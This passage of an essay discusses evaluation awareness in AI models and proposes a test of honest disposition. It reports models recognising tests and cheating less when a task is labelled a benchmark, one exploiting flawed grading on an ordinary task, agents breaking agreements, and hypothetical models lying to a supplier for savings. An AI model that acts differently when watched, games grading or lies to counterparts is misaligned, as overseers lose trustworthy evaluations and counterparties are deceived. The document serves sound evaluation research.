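A model's behavior in a game may also not carry over to other settings because the model detects that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

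Recognising a test can affect an agent's results in business simulations. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. In its reasoning, the model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. The test does include suppliers that cheat or go bust, so this suspicion had some basis. Fable 5.2 placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its caution may have lowered its score, in which case the ranking understates how well it would run a business it believed was real.

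*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more direct experiment, which ran a task designed to tempt models into cheating with and without a line stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

peralice also compared conduct in planted traps with conduct elsewhere. Across a benchmark made up of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. peralice concludes that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding recognisable traps. The post calls its findings tentative, and the main comparison uses a single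 task. If the pattern holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves in ordinary use.

It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in general. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the audit gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

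Opus 5 allows a rough comparison between a company's audit and a competition. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models, days before Andon Labs published the 11 broken agreements. The two findings are compatible, because the lowest rate among several models can still be well above zero and the audit used different situations. But they show that a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

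In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson of Andon Labs says a simulation doesn't show whether a model would treat real customers the same way, or behaves as it does because it believes nobody can suffer. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. If the same model faced the same temptation in a simulation and in a real business, such as the chance to lie when a supplier asks what it currently pays, the comparison would directly test whether its behaviour carries over.

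### A test of disposition

That question from a supplier could be the basis of a better test. Suppose a model buys drinks for a shop at $1.35 a can. A new supplier asks what it pays now and offers 5% less than the answer. On an order of 1,000 cans, claiming to pay $1.00 saves about $330 compared with telling the truth. The model can also decline to answer and get the same price as if it had told the truth. It is told to place a sensible order, with no mention of bluffing.

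The evaluator then changes one condition at a time. In a control version, the supplier's price is fixed, so a lie gains nothing and false answers are probably mistakes. Two models might produce these rates of false answers:

| Condition | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, nothing to gain | 3% | 3% |
| A lie saves $330 | 4% | 25% |
| A lie saves $330, and the prompt announces a test | 4% | 5% |
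| A lie saves $330, and a colleague's lie has just worked | 30% | 45% |
| A lie saves $330, and the prompt tells the model to bluff | 92% | 90% |

Both models make occasional mistakes, and both can lie when told to, so inability doesn't explain X's low rate in the second row. Y lies when lying benefits it, but an evaluator who announced the test would have missed this. X is honest on its own but not after seeing a colleague profit from a lie, so its developer should be wary of deploying it in teams. Evaluators could not have learned any of this from a win rate or bank balance.

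Varying how much money a model saves by lying shows how its honesty changes with the gain. Some models may tell the truth when it costs $3 and lie when it costs $300. The evaluator should also present the same choice as a board game, a business simulation and a routine work email. A model that lies only in the board game probably treats bluffing as part of the rules, which is much less worrying than lying in the email. The partners should also vary and include copies of the model, other companies' models and scripted agents that are always honest.

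Measuring rare misconduct takes many runs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 10% lying rate requires about 430 runs per condition. A full Vending-Bench year with Opus 5.5 costs $476, so 430 of them would cost about $205,000. A short negotiation costs far less and can isolate the same choice of whether to lie. Small samples can also be falsely reassuring, because a model that lies in 39% of runs has about a 5% chance of telling no lies in six runs.

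The evaluator should publish a separate score for conduct beside profit or win rate. If the evaluator instead subtracted a penalty for each lie from the final balance, a model that earned enough could lie constantly and still finish first. The scenarios should stay private, since Fable 5.2 could recall a published one. Even private scenarios may look like tests to a model, so the evaluator should also measure how often the model lies in a sample of records from real work, using the same definition of a lie. A large gap between that rate and the rate in the test would be a reason to distrust the test.
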